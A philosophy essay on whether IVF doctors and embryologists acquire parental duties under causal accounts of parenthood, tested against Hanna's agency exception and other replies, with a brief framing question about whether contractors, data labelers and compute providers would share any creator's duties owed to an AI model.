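# Fertility clinicians who cause children to exist without becoming their parents, and what this implies for those who help make AI models

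## The causal account of parental duty and the objection from fertility clinics

Parental obligation is the weighty duty of particular adults to raise and care for a particular child. Philosophers disagree about how people acquire it. On the causal account, they acquire it by causing the child to exist, whether or not they agreed to it. Doctors and embryologists (the laboratory scientists who handle eggs, sperm and embryos) also cause children to exist when they carry out in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which egg and sperm meet outside the body. Almost nobody thinks these clinicians are the children's parents, and critics of the causal account have made this a standard objection. Companies that build AI models also rely on helpers, such as contractors, data labelers and data center owners. If a model's makers have obligations to it, the replies to the clinic objection bear on which of these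 helpers share them.

### What parents owe

An adult who sees a child drowning in a pond has to pull the child out. That duty falls on whoever happens to be near, applies to any child, and ends once the child is safe. Baron (2020), in *A lost cause?*, contrasts this general duty of rescue with parental obligation, which requires more than keeping a child out of danger. Parents also have to feed, teach and comfort their child for many years, and they owe this only to their own children. Millum (2008), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?*, treats it as a common belief that parents have "weightier duties than they owe other children."

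Philosophers disagree about how much this obligation requires. David Archard holds that people who cause a child to exist must make sure that somebody raises it, but may leave the raising to others. Elizabeth Brake thinks parents owe their children a close daily relationship and must personally supervise much of the children's lives. The more the obligation requires, the harder it is to explain how merely causing a child to exist could produce it.

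Whether fertility clinicians have parental duties is a moral question, whereas courts assign legal parenthood by their own rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) gives the example of an Ontario court that recognized three legal parents in 2007, a lesbian couple and a sperm donor. So a clinician's absence from the birth certificate does not settle what she morally owes the child.

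### Nelson's comparison with damage

James Lindemann Nelson defended the causal account in a 1991 article on surrogacy, starting with examples of accidents. In the passage Baron quotes, you have run over your neighbor with a motorcycle, smashed her Ming vases while waving your arms about, or left an old refrigerator in the yard and children have got trapped in it. Because you caused the harm, you in particular have to repair the damage and remove any remaining danger, whether or not you volunteered to help.

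Causal theorists apply this reasoning to procreation. They argue that a newborn will die if nobody looks after it, and that the people who brought it into existence put it in that danger and so, more than anyone else, have a duty to protect it from it. Philosophers have long disputed whether bringing someone into existence can count as harming them, and Baron grants causal theorists only the more modest claim that it exposes the child to a risk of harm.

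Millum's case of an accidental father shows why people find the account attractive. Gaston and Loretta, casual acquaintances, have sex, and she becomes pregnant even though he used a condom and she was on the pill. Gaston offers to pay for an abortion and tells her that he will not support a child. Loretta has the child and sues him for support. Gaston never agreed to be a father and took every precaution that people expect of a man in his position, yet on the common view he owes the child as much as a man who took none. The causal account explains that he owes support because of what he did, regardless of what he wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017), causal theorists appeal to the strength of this intuition about faulty contraception to motivate their view.

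Porter (2014) writes in *Why and How to Prefer a Causal Account of Parenthood* that causal accounts "have teeth" because, on these accounts, a parent who says "I don't want to" has failed in a duty. She also asks us to imagine a child whom nobody, including its progenitors, wants to raise. A right to care means little unless a particular person has to provide it, and we can use a causal account to identify that person.

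The comparison with damage has two problems that don't depend on fertility clinics. The first is that the neighbor owned her vases before the accident, whereas no child existed before conception to be made worse off. Millum illustrates this with an example from Harry Silverstein. A physician can save a patient only with a drug that will have dangerous side effects later on. The patient will have those later needs because of the physician, but giving him the drug does not by itself oblige her to treat the side effects. It would do so only if she could have given him a drug without them. Parents resemble the physician who has no such alternative, since they cannot create a child who needs nothing. The second problem is how much procreators would owe. Brake argues that even if they do owe compensation, they owe only a reasonable assurance of a minimally decent life, which she calls procreative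 costs. That is much less than love and years of close involvement.

Porter responds by dropping compensation altogether. Suppose you are dining with a friend before a train journey, and she leaves the table to take an urgent call just before the waiter comes. She won't eat unless you order for her. You may order, provided you do your best to choose well, which rules out lobster if she is allergic to shellfish. Porter, drawing on Kant, thinks that causing someone to exist is likewise choosing for them when they cannot choose, but that whether existence was a good choice depends on what the chooser does afterwards. This account avoids the physician example because it doesn't require that the child was harmed. But it doesn't exclude clinicians from parental duty, since an embryologist who makes an embryo on purpose looks more like someone placing an order than Gaston does.

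The main rival is the voluntarist account, on which people have parental obligations only if they voluntarily take them on. Kennedy, in *Willing Mothers*, defends it as the only account of parenthood that remains potentially viable. Brake, its best-known defender, does not require a ceremony or even a conscious decision. She holds that someone who continues a pregnancy, buys baby clothes and takes the infant home has tacitly accepted the role. Her account has no trouble with clinicians, who do not accept that role, but it does have trouble with Gaston. Brake replies that he still has the general duty of rescue, that considerations of social justice may justify making biological fathers pay support, and that men who procreate recklessly wrong the mother. Porter finds this unconvincing. She argues that the absent father disturbs us because he wrongs the child, and that the hospital's doctors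 and nurses are often better placed than he is to rescue a newborn, yet nobody expects them to go on supporting it. Her point about the hospital staff is a good one, but it also raises a problem for causal theorists, who have to explain why medical staff have no such duty.

### The too many parents objection

The difficulty is already visible in Gaston's case. Millum asks why Gaston should be responsible when the manufacturers of imperfect contraceptives, the would-be grandparents and the obstetricians are also among the causes of the child's existence. Applied to IVF, the objection consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

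1. Whoever causes a child to exist owes it parental care.
2. IVF clinicians cause children to exist.
3. IVF clinicians do not owe those children parental care.

Claims 1 and 2 together entail that clinicians owe parental care, which contradicts claim 3. The critic accepts claims 2 and 3 and concludes that claim 1, the simplest form of the causal account, is false.

Baron quotes Bernard Prusak, who wrote in *The Costs of Procreation* (2011) that "it is unlikely that we would want to call the embryologist and clinician parents" or say that they have parental obligations. She lists Prusak among the defenders of the causal account, and notes that both its defenders and its critics have raised this worry.

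In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on parenthood, the extra people whom the causal account risks counting as parents are would-be grandparents who urged the couple to have a child and the friend who introduced the couple. Each may be a but-for cause of the child, meaning that the child would not have existed without them, but such causes are far too common for everyone who supplies one to count as a parent. This version of the objection is fairly weak, because a causal theorist can answer that the couple freely decided to have a child after the matchmaking, and that responsibility goes back no further than that decision.

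Clinicians are harder for the causal account to exclude from parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egg and sperm donation describes the general objection that causal theorists have no principled way of sorting the people in the causal chain who become parents from those who do not. It then discusses a more targeted version from *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation* (Hanna 2019). Medical professionals control the eggs and sperm and often perform the steps on which conception depends, so in many cases they are causally closer to the child's conception than the donor is. A theorist who says that donors are parents because they caused the child to exist therefore has to address whether the embryologist, who did at least as much, is a parent too.

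### Where the replies attack the argument

One reply is to deny claim 2. Everyone agrees that the child would not exist without the clinician, but ordinary morality and law often hold people responsible only for results they proximately caused, meaning that their act was close enough to the result and no later free act came in between. Nelson counts the genetic parents' acts as close to conception and jointly sufficient for it, and gives the clinicians' contribution less weight. If he is right, claim 2 is false in the sense of "cause" that matters.

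Hanna keeps claim 2 and adds an exception to claim 1 for people who act on someone else's behalf and have good reason to expect that person to meet any resulting obligations. The exception covers clinicians who work for willing patients, but not the patients themselves.

People also appeal to the clinician's professional role. Millum remarks that it seems strange to suppose a midwife or obstetrician could acquire parental responsibilities by carrying out her professional duties. This also amends claim 1, but differently from Hanna's exception, which depends on what this clinician could expect of these patients. If she has strong grounds to think they will abandon the child, she loses Hanna's exception but is still a professional doing her job. On Millum's account, roles matter because a community's conventions give certain acts the meaning of taking on a child, much as they give certain words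 the meaning of a promise. Sex can have that meaning, but delivering a stranger's baby doesn't. A causal theorist can't simply adopt this explanation, because convention would then determine which of the people who cause a child to exist become its parents, and causation would no longer explain parental duty. Baron argues that any limit of this sort turns the causal account into some other theory.

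That leaves claim 3, which few people want to deny outright but which is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that clinicians owe the child nothing. Porter distinguishes parents from makers, her word for anyone who contributes in the relevant way to causing a child to exist, and she allows that IVF technicians may be makers. On her account, a maker must see that the child gets proper care and must step in as a parent if nobody else will, although the commitments of willing parents normally override that second duty. In *Parents by Procreation*, Strauss (2025) draws a weaker conclusion from the law of accidents, that a person who helps create an infant has a special duty to ensure that it receives care, but that this duty is too weak to ground parenthood. Baron thinks even this duty is too demanding for a technician whose task ended years ago.

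We are very confident that fertility clinicians are not the parents of the children they help create, but much less confident that they have no special duties to those children at all. This difference matters a good deal for AI, because nobody supposes that the people who rate a chatbot's answers are its parents, and any duties they have to it would presumably be more limited than a parent's.

### Who does what in a clinic and in a training run

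The patients start the process in an IVF clinic. They are the commissioning party, the people for whom the clinic makes the child, and they usually intend to raise it. Often they supply both the eggs and the sperm; otherwise a donor supplies one or both. The fertility doctor prescribes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collects them with a needle through the vaginal wall. The embryologist fertilizes the eggs in the laboratory, either by leaving each one among many sperm or by injecting a single sperm into it, and tends the embryos as they grow. Three to five days later, the doctor transfers one or more embryos to the uterus of the patient or a surrogate. Nurses, counselors and managers support the treatment without handling the embryos.

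The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first using enormous quantities of text and other data, then using narrower examples, ratings and practice tasks that push the model toward the behavior its developers want. The AI company is the commissioning party because it decides that the model should exist, chooses its design and training methods, and afterwards controls it, including whether anyone keeps running it.

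The company also pays outsiders to help. A contractor is a person or firm that does part of the technical work, such as building practice tasks or running a stage of the training. A data labeler writes, ranks or marks examples the model learns from, often through a staffing firm and often without knowing which model the work is for. A compute provider supplies the data centers and processors used for training, and may know little about the model beyond how much computing the customer has booked. Some AI companies own their data centers and fill this role themselves.

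Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI models have experiences or interests, so it is unsettled whether anyone can owe a model anything. If the company that makes a model does owe it a creator's duties, meaning special duties to a being that one has made, do the contractors, labelers and compute providers owe it those duties too?

IVF patients commission a child but leave the decisive laboratory work to clinicians, so the patients are responsible for the project while the clinicians are closer to conception. An AI company, by contrast, usually does much of the decisive work with its own staff. It is more like a couple who run their own laboratory and hire help for the parts they cannot manage alone.

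## The embryologist who joins one egg and one sperm

The most direct answer to the too many parents objection is that clinicians don't cause the child to exist in the sense that matters. Whether this is true depends on who does what, and in what order. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), a form of IVF, an embryologist puts a single sperm into each egg. ICSI is a hard case for this answer because the couple need not be in the building when conception begins.

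### One treatment cycle

Suppose Nadia and Paul want a child, but Paul has too few sperm to fertilize an egg unaided. Nadia injects herself with hormones for about ten to twelve days, while a fertility doctor sets the dose and follows the eggs' growth by ultrasound. Nadia can stop the injections at any point, and the doctor can cancel the cycle if her ovaries respond too weakly or so strongly that she is in danger. A last injection brings the eggs to maturity. About 36 hours later, the doctor sedates Nadia and collects the eggs, perhaps ten. This takes about twenty minutes. Paul produces a semen sample the same morning. Neither has anything more to do before conception, though either can still call the clinic and withdraw.

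The embryologist strips away the cells that surround each egg and sets aside the immature eggs. Two to six hours after the collection, she puts some of Paul's sperm under a microscope, looks for one that swims well and has a normal shape, and stops it by striking its tail with a fine glass needle. She draws it into the needle, holds the egg steady with a second instrument, pushes the needle through the egg's shell and membrane, and leaves the sperm inside. She repeats this with a different sperm for each mature egg. She could refuse, and there is no embryo until somebody injects the eggs. The next morning she checks each egg for two small nuclei, one from each parent, which show that fertilization has worked, as it does in roughly seven eggs out of ten.

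The embryos then spend three to five days in an incubator. The embryologist grades them by their appearance, and she, the doctor and the couple decide which one to transfer and whether to freeze the others. Any of them, often including Paul, can still stop the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *Evans v. the United Kingdom*, in which a couple separated after creating embryos and the man asked for them to be destroyed. The law required both partners' consent for treatment to continue.

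The transfer takes a few minutes. The embryologist loads the embryo into a thin tube, and the doctor passes the tube through Nadia's cervix. If the embryo implants, a blood test about two weeks after the transfer will show that she is pregnant, and the birth comes about 38 weeks after the injection. After the doctor withdraws the tube, only Nadia can stop the process, and only where the law lets her end a pregnancy.

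### Four tests of causation

Nearly everyone connected to a child's conception passes the but-for test. Palacios-González (2017), in *Does egg donation for mitochondrial replacement techniques generate parental responsibilities?*, imagines a couple who take the day's only bus to a hotel and conceive a child there. Without the bus driver, that child would not exist. By the same standard, Nadia, Paul, the doctor, the embryologist and the friend who introduced the couple are all causes of the child.

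Porter (2012), in *The Moral Status of Babies and Our Obligations to Them*, has the opposite worry, that the but-for test may leave out most parents. She reasons that most attempts to bring egg and sperm together fail, so a couple could easily have done exactly what they did and had no child. But this shows only that their act did not guarantee a child. The test concerns what would have happened without the act, and without it there would have been no child. The test fails for the usual reason, which is that it counts too many people as parents.

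J. L. Mackie's notion of an INUS condition is meant to be more selective. Such a condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In Porter's example, lightning strikes the aerial of a house with a very dry timber frame, and the house burns down. The lightning would not have been enough without the dry timber, and the house might have caught fire some other way. But the lightning was necessary to the way this fire came about. The embryologist's injection fits the definition equally well. It could not produce a child without an egg, a sperm and a womb, but it was a necessary part of the set of events that produced this one.

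Mackie also required the set to be minimal, containing only what we must mention for the result to follow. Once we have said that two people made a baby together, we needn't add how they met, so the set excludes the matchmaker. Porter thinks it excludes the midwife too. She accepts that it includes IVF doctors and gamete donors, and calls them makers rather than parents.

The rule may not sort people the way she suggests. Porter says that in an ordinary birth the minimal set probably contains only the fact that this egg fused with this sperm and was gestated, because how the two came together is a detail. If so, the embryologist's needle is also a detail, and the rule excludes her. But then sex is a detail too, and the rule also excludes Gaston, the accidental father. If we instead include the people whose act brought the egg and sperm together, then in ICSI we include the embryologist. Neither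 reading includes the couple while excluding the embryologist. By Baron's argument against non-causal limits, a causal theorist can't fix this by appealing to the couple's intentions or to the fact that the egg and sperm were theirs.

Nelson's test looks stricter. It requires the parents' acts to be close to conception and jointly sufficient for it. *Parental Obligations Stem from Causal Action, Not Mere Biology*, by the libertarian writer Jake Desyllas, quotes a passage on supplying one's gametes (eggs or sperm) in which Nelson adds that the acts must be coordinated and must not result from other people's force or fraud. Sex meets these conditions well enough. Most intercourse doesn't lead to conception, so it is rarely sufficient in the strict sense, but Nelson presumably means that nobody else has to do anything.

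In ICSI, someone besides the couple has to act. As Baron objects, the acts of a couple who use IVF are not jointly sufficient for conception without the clinician's. If the laboratory leaves Nadia's eggs in one dish and Paul's sperm in another, the eggs will be useless within a day or so. We could widen the group until its members' acts are sufficient, but it would then include the embryologist and the doctor who collected the eggs.

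Proximity is worse for Nelson, because the embryologist is closer to conception than anyone. Paul finished his part hours before the injection, and a sperm donor may have finished his years before, since sperm can be stored in liquid nitrogen. Proximity gives a sensible answer in some cases. Palacios-González imagines a man who gives a laboratory a semen sample to test for a low sperm count, and a technician uses it in somebody's IVF treatment by mistake. The but-for test makes the man responsible for the child. Proximity explains why he isn't, but it does so by shifting responsibility to the technician, which doesn't help someone who wants to move responsibility away from the laboratory.

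Perhaps distance in time is the wrong measure. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we normally trace responsibility back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and no further. In their example, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. On their view, only the second person caused the forest fire. By the same rule, the embryologist would be responsible for the conception and Nadia and Paul would not, because the injection is free, deliberate and informed, and it comes after everything they did to bring the conception about.

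A defender of the rule can fairly object that it doesn't relieve the couple of responsibility here. Hart and Honoré specified that the person with the petrol was not acting in concert with the first person, whereas the embryologist is doing what the couple asked her to do. But she isn't relieved either, because the rule only relieves people who acted earlier, and she acted last.

The table takes conception as the result and applies the last test literally, without the exception for people acting in concert.

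| | But-for cause | INUS condition, as Porter applies it | Nelson's proximity and joint sufficiency | Last free act before conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple who supply egg and sperm | Yes | Yes | Fairly near; sufficient only with the clinicians | No |
| Sperm donor | Yes | Yes | Often remote; sufficient only with the clinicians | No |
| Doctor who collects the eggs | Yes | Yes | Fairly near; needed for sufficiency | No |
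| Embryologist | Yes | Yes | Nearest; needed for sufficiency | Yes |
| Doctor who transfers the embryo | Only of the later birth | Only of the later birth | No | No |
| Friend who introduced the couple | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four tests picks out the couple without also picking out the embryologist.

### Consent to transfer and the pregnancy

The best repair is to treat the child, rather than the embryo, as the result. Parents owe care to a child, and many people would deny that a five-day-old embryo in an incubator is already a child. Nadia decides, freely and with full information, whether to have the embryo placed in her body, and then she carries it for months. If her consent and pregnancy break the causal chain, the embryologist is no longer responsible, since the embryo might otherwise have stayed in a freezer for good.

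This repair works for the embryologist, but the doctor who performs the transfer acts after Nadia has consented and could still refuse. If the last free act before the pregnancy is the one that counts, it is the doctor's. The repair therefore replaces the embryologist with a doctor who had less to do with making the embryo.

To exclude the doctor as well, we have to count Nadia's decision to continue the pregnancy as an intervening act. Where abortion is legal and available, that decision is hers, and it comes after everything the clinic and Paul did. Paul would then owe the child nothing as its cause. Neither would Gaston, since Loretta freely chose to have the child, yet his case was one of the main attractions of the causal account. And if Nadia and Paul had hired a surrogate, the surrogate's decision would come last, which would make her responsible and relieve the two people who commissioned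 the child.

Nelson could not accept the repair anyway. He holds that the fetus exists from conception and that gestation is the first nurturing its mother gives it. On that view, nothing Nadia does later can come between the embryologist's act and the start of the child's existence. Desyllas (2025) argues more generally, in *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?*, that if the duty begins only after conception, its source must be the decision not to abort, and a theory that traces the duty to that decision is a theory of voluntary choice. He is writing against abortion, but people who disagree with him about abortion can accept the point. If we place the act that creates the duty later, it looks more like someone accepting the child.

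### This child or a child

Even a poor semen sample usually contains a great many sperm, each carrying a different selection of the man's genes. The embryologist took one that looked healthy. A colleague would probably have taken another, and she might have too if she had looked a minute later. On a common view of identity, a different sperm would have made a different person, as distinct from this child as a sibling would be. Baron, citing Derek Parfit's discussion of conception and identity, concludes that the technician who brings egg and sperm together is necessary for this specific child's existence.

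She has much less effect on whether the couple have a child at all. If she had been ill that day, a colleague would have injected the eggs, and Nadia and Paul would have had about the same chance of a baby. So she is a but-for cause of this child, but not of the couple's having a child. The couple are but-for causes of both.

It is easy to confuse a couple having a child with a particular child coming into existence. Palacios-González does this when he applies the INUS definition to a woman who donates an egg for mitochondrial replacement, a technique that combines the intended mother's nuclear DNA with the rest of another woman's egg. He says the donor's contribution is necessary because a different donor would have meant a different child. But he calls the whole set of conditions unnecessary because the couple could have adopted. Adoption would have given the couple a child without bringing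 this one into existence.

Parental obligation is a duty to a particular child, and the child Nadia and Paul have to feed came from the sperm the embryologist picked. A causal theorist might leave the embryologist out by saying that only the couple's having a child matters, but would then have to explain how causing somebody or other to exist creates a duty to this particular person.

On the other hand, determining which child exists can't by itself create much of a duty. In ordinary conception, a phone call that delays a couple by five minutes will probably change which sperm reaches the egg, and nobody thinks the caller owes the child anything. The embryologist differs from the caller because she is trying to produce a child, although she can't see the sperm's genes and so doesn't know which child it will be.

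Giuliana Fuscaldo builds a theory on this difference. She holds that anyone whose free act foreseeably results in a birth has responsibilities for the child, but she adds that nobody is suggesting IVF clinicians have duties to all the children they help to produce. Palacios-González replies that her conditions imply that they do. An embryologist who injects eggs can foresee a birth far more easily than Gaston could, and so can a bus driver who agrees, in her own time, to take a couple to their hotel after they tell her they are going there to conceive.

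### Whether being replaceable excuses

The embryologist could still say that if she hadn't done it, a colleague would have. In other settings this is a poor excuse. If you hit a pedestrian with your car, you have to stop and help him, even if the car behind you would have hit him anyway. Having done nothing wrong doesn't excuse her either. Brake objects to the causal account that a homeowner isn't morally responsible for an accident on her icy path if a blizzard made it impossible to clear. Nelson replies that a driver who hits someone despite taking every care still has a special responsibility to help. Porter sides with Nelson, because the homeowner did nothing to bring on the blizzard, whereas the driver could have stayed at home. The embryologist is like the driver in this respect, because she could also have stayed at home.

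Replaceability would also excuse people whom a causal theorist wants to hold responsible. Suppose Loretta had been determined to go home with somebody that night and several other men would have been willing. Gaston would then have been replaceable, but he would owe the child just as much. Suppose also that Nadia lives in a region with only one embryologist who can perform ICSI. That embryologist is irreplaceable, but she is no more the child's parent than an embryologist in a city with forty others would be.

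Besides, whether someone is replaceable depends on which plan we hold fixed. Given Nadia and Paul's plan to have a child, anyone with the training could have replaced the embryologist. But given the clinic's plan to treat three couples on Tuesday, Nadia and Paul are replaceable, since another couple on the waiting list would have taken their place. Holding the couple's plan fixed seems natural because they are the ones who want a child to raise. But this reason appeals to their intentions, so Baron's objection to using intentions to limit a causal account applies here too.

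### Moschella's genetic alternative

Moschella (2014), in *Rethinking the moral permissibility of gamete donation*, agrees with Nelson that gamete donation is morally troubling, but she doesn't think his theory can show why. She objects that he does not explain why donors bear "any greater responsibility than doctors or other proximate agent causes of the child's existence." An agent cause is someone who causes something by acting. Fuscaldo draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that doctors also cause the child to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her as arguing that, among all the people who create a child through assisted reproduction, those who supply the gametes do nothing especially significant.

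Moschella therefore bases parental obligation on genetic parenthood. A child gets its genetic identity from its genetic parents, and she regards this as a personal relationship that begins at conception and obliges them to raise the child themselves unless they are incompetent to do so. She calls the genetic parents biological causes, combining Aristotle's material cause (what a thing is made of) and formal cause (what makes it the kind of thing it is). The embryologist is an efficient cause, meaning that she starts the change, so she doesn't acquire a parental obligation however close to conception she acts. Moschella says that doctors and nurses act properly when they help create children they don't intend to raise.

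This excludes clinicians more cleanly than any of the four tests, but it has drawbacks. If someone steals a man's sperm and makes a child with it, the man acquires a duty to the child. Moschella accepts this, and compares him to someone who must bring up a seven-year-old sister after the rest of their family has been murdered. The comparison is not very close, because the survivor already knows the sister and has lived with her. Porter asks why a biological fact should create a moral duty at all. She cites Michael Austin's point that twins are more alike genetically than parent and child, so if genetic similarity created parental duties, twins would be each other's parents. Moschella could answer that a child's genes come from its parents, whereas neither twin's genes come from the other. But this brings back the idea that the parents are, in some sense, where the child came from.

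Palacios-González has a harder case for any purely genetic theory. A researcher builds an egg and a sperm from organic matter that never belonged to a human being, makes an embryo from them, transfers it to herself and has a baby. The child has no genetic parents, so on a purely genetic theory nobody is responsible for it. He finds that absurd and thinks the researcher is responsible. She also carries the child, so we can't be sure that her laboratory work makes her responsible. But if a surrogate had carried it for her, many people would still hold the researcher responsible, even though she would have done little except work that embryologists and other scientists do.

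### Desyllas on creating a child in peril

Desyllas wants to keep the causal account based on acts. In *Parental Obligations Stem from Causal Action, Not Mere Biology*, he objects that if the biological tie created the duty, a woman who became pregnant through rape would have parental obligations. On his view she has none, because she did nothing to make her egg available. For the same reason, a man would presumably have no obligations either if someone stole his sperm.

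His 2025 article gives his own version of the causal theorists' argument from the newborn's danger. He stresses that this danger is a reasonably foreseeable result of what the child's creators did and that the child never consented to it, and he concludes that they must raise the child until it can look after itself. Unlike Nelson's duty to repair damage, this duty is meant to keep a danger from becoming harm. Parents also cannot cancel it by pointing out that life is a gift, just as giving a passenger a million dollars would not entitle a pilot to parachute out and leave the passenger to crash.

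Desyllas says that people who make their gametes available, whether through sex or through IVF, bear "ultimate causal responsibility" for the child. He concludes that sperm and egg donors have parental obligations and gestational surrogates don't. He doesn't discuss embryologists or fertility doctors, but every step of his argument applies to the embryologist. She acts freely and can foresee a birth, and the child she helps to make is as helpless as any other and likewise hasn't consented.

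Only the word "ultimate" excludes the embryologist, and Desyllas doesn't define it. If it means the people who started the project, it covers Nadia and Paul but not a sperm donor who answered a clinic's advertisement, and Desyllas insists that donors can't get rid of their duty in that way. If it refers to proximity and joint sufficiency, as his quotation from Nelson suggests, it fails in ICSI for the reasons already given. He also can't rely on Rivka Weinberg's comparison of gametes with hazardous material, because the embryologist is the one handling them during the injection.

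Porter mentions someone who steals an egg and a sperm and makes a baby with them. She counts this person as a cause of the baby, and most of us would hold the thief responsible for the child. If the thief uses ICSI, he does the same thing as the embryologist. He is as close to conception as she is and knows as little about which child will result. The obvious difference is that Nadia and Paul asked the embryologist to do it.

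## The doctor who acts for paying patients

Hanna bases his reply to the "too many parents" objection on that kind of request. He accepts that clinicians help cause the child to exist, but he thinks that when people act on someone else's behalf, what they cause is often for that person to deal with.

### An employee, a factory and a stream

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna's exception has two conditions. Someone who causes a result has no special obligation to deal with it if (a) she acts for the sake of another person, in a relationship like that of an employee to an employer, and (b) she has reasonable assurance that this person will see to any obligations that result. We can call (b) the assurance condition.

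The supporting example is an employee whose assigned task produces pollutants that her employer has promised to clean up but doesn't. Suppose Ana runs a dyeing vat at a textile factory. Every evening she drains the vat into a tank, and the company pays a haulier to take the waste away for treatment. Then the company stops paying him, and the tank overflows into a stream. If Ana sees dead fish, she should tell somebody, perhaps sooner than a passer-by would, because she knows what was in the tank. But few people would say that she has to clean the stream because she filled the tank.

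The company was responsible for the waste even while it sat safely in the tank, when Ana was the last person to have done anything to it. So the company's decision to stop paying, which came after her work, is not the only reason she escapes responsibility.

The example is persuasive partly for reasons unrelated to acting for someone else. Ana couldn't clean a stream herself, and the company has the money and kept the profit from the cloth. Consider a smaller mess. A shop assistant stacks six tins of solvent behind the shop because her manager tells her to, and he promises to take them to the dump on Friday but forgets. It would be decent of her to spend twenty minutes taking them herself, but he is still the one who failed to do something he had to do. This intuition is weaker if the manager has died and the tins are leaking beside a playground. Many of us would then expect the assistant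 to deal with them first, because she put them there. A child whose commissioning parents back out raises the same doubt in a far more serious form.

### An ordinary fertility doctor

Nadia and Paul's doctor doesn't work for them quite as Ana works for the factory. They don't set her hours or tell her how to collect an egg, and her salary may come from a clinic or a public health service. She is more like a builder than an employee. Courts generally hold employers liable for harm that their employees negligently do at work, but are much less ready to hold a customer liable for a builder's negligence. But Hanna asks only for something like employment, and the doctor is like Ana in that other people set the aim of her work and can call it off. Nadia and Paul decided to have a child, and they can stop the treatment at any time before the transfer.

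The doctor also has good evidence that Nadia and Paul will look after the child. They have put up with injections, waiting and expense to have one, which is more evidence than we have about most couples who conceive at home, and she has met them several times. In Britain, a clinic must take account of the welfare of any child who may be born, including the child's need for supportive parenting, before treating a woman. The doctor can't be certain, because people who badly want a child sometimes neglect it, but she doesn't have to be. She also doesn't have to expect the couple to do everything themselves, because parents can meet some of their obligations by hiring a nanny. The embryologist may never meet the couple, so she relies on the doctor to have turned away people whom nobody should help to have a child.

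Unlike the causal tests, the exception separates the couple from the clinicians. Nadia and Paul can't use it, because everyone else is acting for them. Gaston can't use it either, because he had sex with Loretta for his own reasons and nobody had undertaken to raise a child. The thief who makes a baby from a stolen egg and sperm does the same work as the embryologist, but he can't use the exception because he does that work for himself.

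### Unfit patients, unpaid doctors and wrongful requests

Suppose that the doctor's next patients have lost two children to foster care after starving them, and they tell her that they mean to leave the new baby with whoever will have it. She treats them anyway, acting for them just as she acted for Nadia and Paul, but with no assurance that the child will be cared for. Almost everyone would say that she has done wrong. Many would add that she owes the child more than a stranger does, and that she should warn social services before the birth and perhaps help pay for the child's care. We would judge Ana in a similar way if she had known all along that the company was pumping her waste into the stream. So acting for someone else isn't enough to excuse the doctor.

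Hardly anyone believes that the doctor becomes the child's parent and has to bring the child up, with the couple or instead of them. But the simple causal account implies this if the exception doesn't apply to her. Baron cites a more modest idea from the philosopher Tim Bayne, that fertility doctors should exercise their role in procreation responsibly, which might mean treating only people who meet certain criteria. This duty applies before conception, and a doctor can deserve blame for breaking it without becoming a parent. The assurance condition explains well why she shouldn't have treated this couple, but not why she still isn't a parent after treating them.

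Suppose the doctor now treats couples for free. She is no more a parent than when she charged, so her fee can't have been what excused her. A fee might even count against her, because one reason for making the factory deal with its waste is that it profits from producing it. Her motives don't seem to matter either. A doctor who dislikes her patients and cares only about money still acts for them, while one who used a couple's stored eggs and sperm to make an embryo as a surprise, out of affection, would not. What matters in (a) is that the people who will have the child asked for the work and could stop it. Employment is one common arrangement of this kind.

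The exception also fails if the act is wrong in itself. A hired killer acts for his client, but he is still responsible for the death, even if he has excellent assurance that the client will pay money already set aside for the victim's children.

Fertility doctors get requests like this. Tay-Sachs disease destroys a child's nerve cells, and its most common form usually kills the child by about the age of five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people argue that it is immoral to knowingly bring a child with the disease into the world. Suppose a couple learn that an embryo has it and ask the doctor to transfer that embryo anyway. They are devoted to each other and to the child they hope to have, and nobody doubts that they will care for it until it dies. Both of Hanna's conditions hold. But if creating the child wrongs it, the parents' care won't remove that wrong,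 so the doctor can't defend herself by saying that they asked her to do it and will look after the child.

The exception therefore has to cover only acts that are permissible so long as somebody meets the obligations they create. This makes it awkward for some causal accounts. Nelson compares procreation to smashing a neighbor's vases, and if a client hires you to smash vases and breaks a promise to pay for them, you have to pay instead. David Benatar argues that it is always worse to exist than never to have existed. If he is right, every successful fertility treatment makes somebody worse off, and fertility doctors are much like the person hired to smash the vases. The exception fits Porter's account better, because you may order a meal for an absent friend so long as you do your best to choose well.

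This restriction also explains the case of the unfit couple. It is wrong to create a child whom nobody will look after, so the doctor may help other people have a child only if she has reasonable assurance that someone will care for it.

### What follows for sperm and egg donors

A donor provides eggs or sperm so that other people can have a child, and both sides expect those people to raise it. So the donor, too, seems to act for others with reasonable assurance that they will raise the child. Hanna concludes that if the exception frees the doctor, it also frees the donor. This is a serious problem for the causal theorists who most need the exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nelson, Fuscaldo and Jeffrey Blustein all use causal accounts to argue that donors have parental responsibilities. They can't consistently excuse the doctor for acting on the patients' behalf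 and still hold the donor responsible, since the donor also acts on their behalf.

They might answer that donors have less assurance that the child will be cared for. The doctor has met Nadia and Paul, whereas a man who sells his sperm to a bank knows nothing about the people who will use it. Benatar, who thinks parents can transfer their responsibilities, argues that many donors do too little to make sure their offspring will have adequate care. This is a fair criticism of some donors, but it doesn't distinguish donors from clinicians, because an embryologist who never meets her patients knows no more about them than the donor does, and both rely on the clinic. It also gives no reason to hold a man responsible if he donates to a couple he has known for twenty years.

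Another answer is that a donor doesn't work for anybody. In *The Moral Complexity of Sperm Donation* (2008), Weinberg describes the standard donor as selling sperm to an agency and waiving his parental rights. Perhaps a seller isn't much like an employee, but neither is the firm that sells dye to Ana's factory, and we are even less inclined to make that firm clean the stream.

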